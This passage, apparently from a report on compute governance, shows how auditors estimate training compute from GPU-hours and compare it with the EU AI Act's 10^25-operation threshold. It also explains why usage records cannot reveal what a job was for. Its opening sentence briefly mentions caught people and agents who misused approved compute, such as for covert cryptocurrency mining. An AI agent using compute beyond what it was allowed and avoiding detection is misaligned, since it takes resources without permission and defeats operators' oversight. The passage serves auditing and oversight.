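These cases can't show how common misuse is, because they include only people and agents who were caught. A user who mines cryptocurrency for an hour a day inside an approved job, without creating unusual network traffic, might never be detected.

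### From GPU-hours to training compute

Regulators often want to know how much arithmetic a developer used to train a model, since this is a rough guide to the model's capabilities. An auditor can estimate it from the usage records:

operations = GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

An H100's peak speed is about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion calculations per second, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation here means the share of that peak that the program achieves. (Many monitoring tools report a different figure, the share of time in which the GPU was doing anything at all, which is usually higher.) If 1,000 H100s run for 30 days at 40%:

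1,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, almost ten times as many. The same 1,000 GPUs would need about 293 days to perform that many operations.

An auditor who doesn't know the utilisation can still calculate the maximum number of operations a program could have performed, because no program can exceed the hardware's peak speed. At 100% utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 2.8 million H100-hours.

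| H100-hours | Operations at 40% | Maximum in 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (the student's award) | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 720,000 (the example above) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.4 million (the largest award in UKRI's open-access call) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 million (the main run of the largest Apertus model) | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first three are below the EU's threshold whatever the utilisation was. In the last row, GPU-hours can't settle the question, because the total passes 10²⁵ if utilisation was above 47%. A common rule of thumb gives a second estimate:

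operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An auditor can estimate the computation used in training from the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and tokens (the words and pieces of words in its training data). The scheduler records neither, so the auditor has to get them from the developer. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. If its GPUs had the peak speed of an H100, utilisation was about 30%.

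Some developers train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can do about twice as fast. This halves the safe limit to about 1.4 million H100-hours, though UKRI's largest award still falls just below it. The threshold also applies to all of a model's training combined. A developer could use a million H100-hours on each of three clusters and pass 10²⁵ operations, even though each cluster's records would show usage below the limit.

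### Why GPU-hours don't reveal purpose

In the example, the scheduler would record the same 720,000 GPU-hours whether the hardware was used to train one language model, run 10,000 small experiments, simulate the climate, answer customers' questions or mine cryptocurrency.

Other records help narrow down what a job was doing. A job that uses 1,000 GPUs at once, with heavy traffic between them, looks more like training a large model than 1,000 separate experiments. But some scientific simulations also produce heavy traffic, and a user can give a job any name. The stored script may do little more than run a file called "train.py", which the user can change the next day. A centre could save a hash of that file when the job starts. If the user later hands over the file, the hash would prove whether it is the same one, but somebody would still have to read the program to learn what it does.

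Even an audit record that includes the complete program may not show why someone ran it. A model that predicts how proteins behave could help to design a vaccine or a toxin. Reviewers can ask about purpose before they approve a project, but their record shows only what the applicant told them. Similarly, the "safety" and "capabilities" labels that a company might give its own jobs show only how the company described them.

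GPU-hours can still help an operator decide which projects to check. The main section of Isambard-AI can fit at most 32 projects a year that use 1.4 million GPU-hours each. The operator could reasonably ask all of them for their training logs, and not ask a student with 5,000 GPU-hours.
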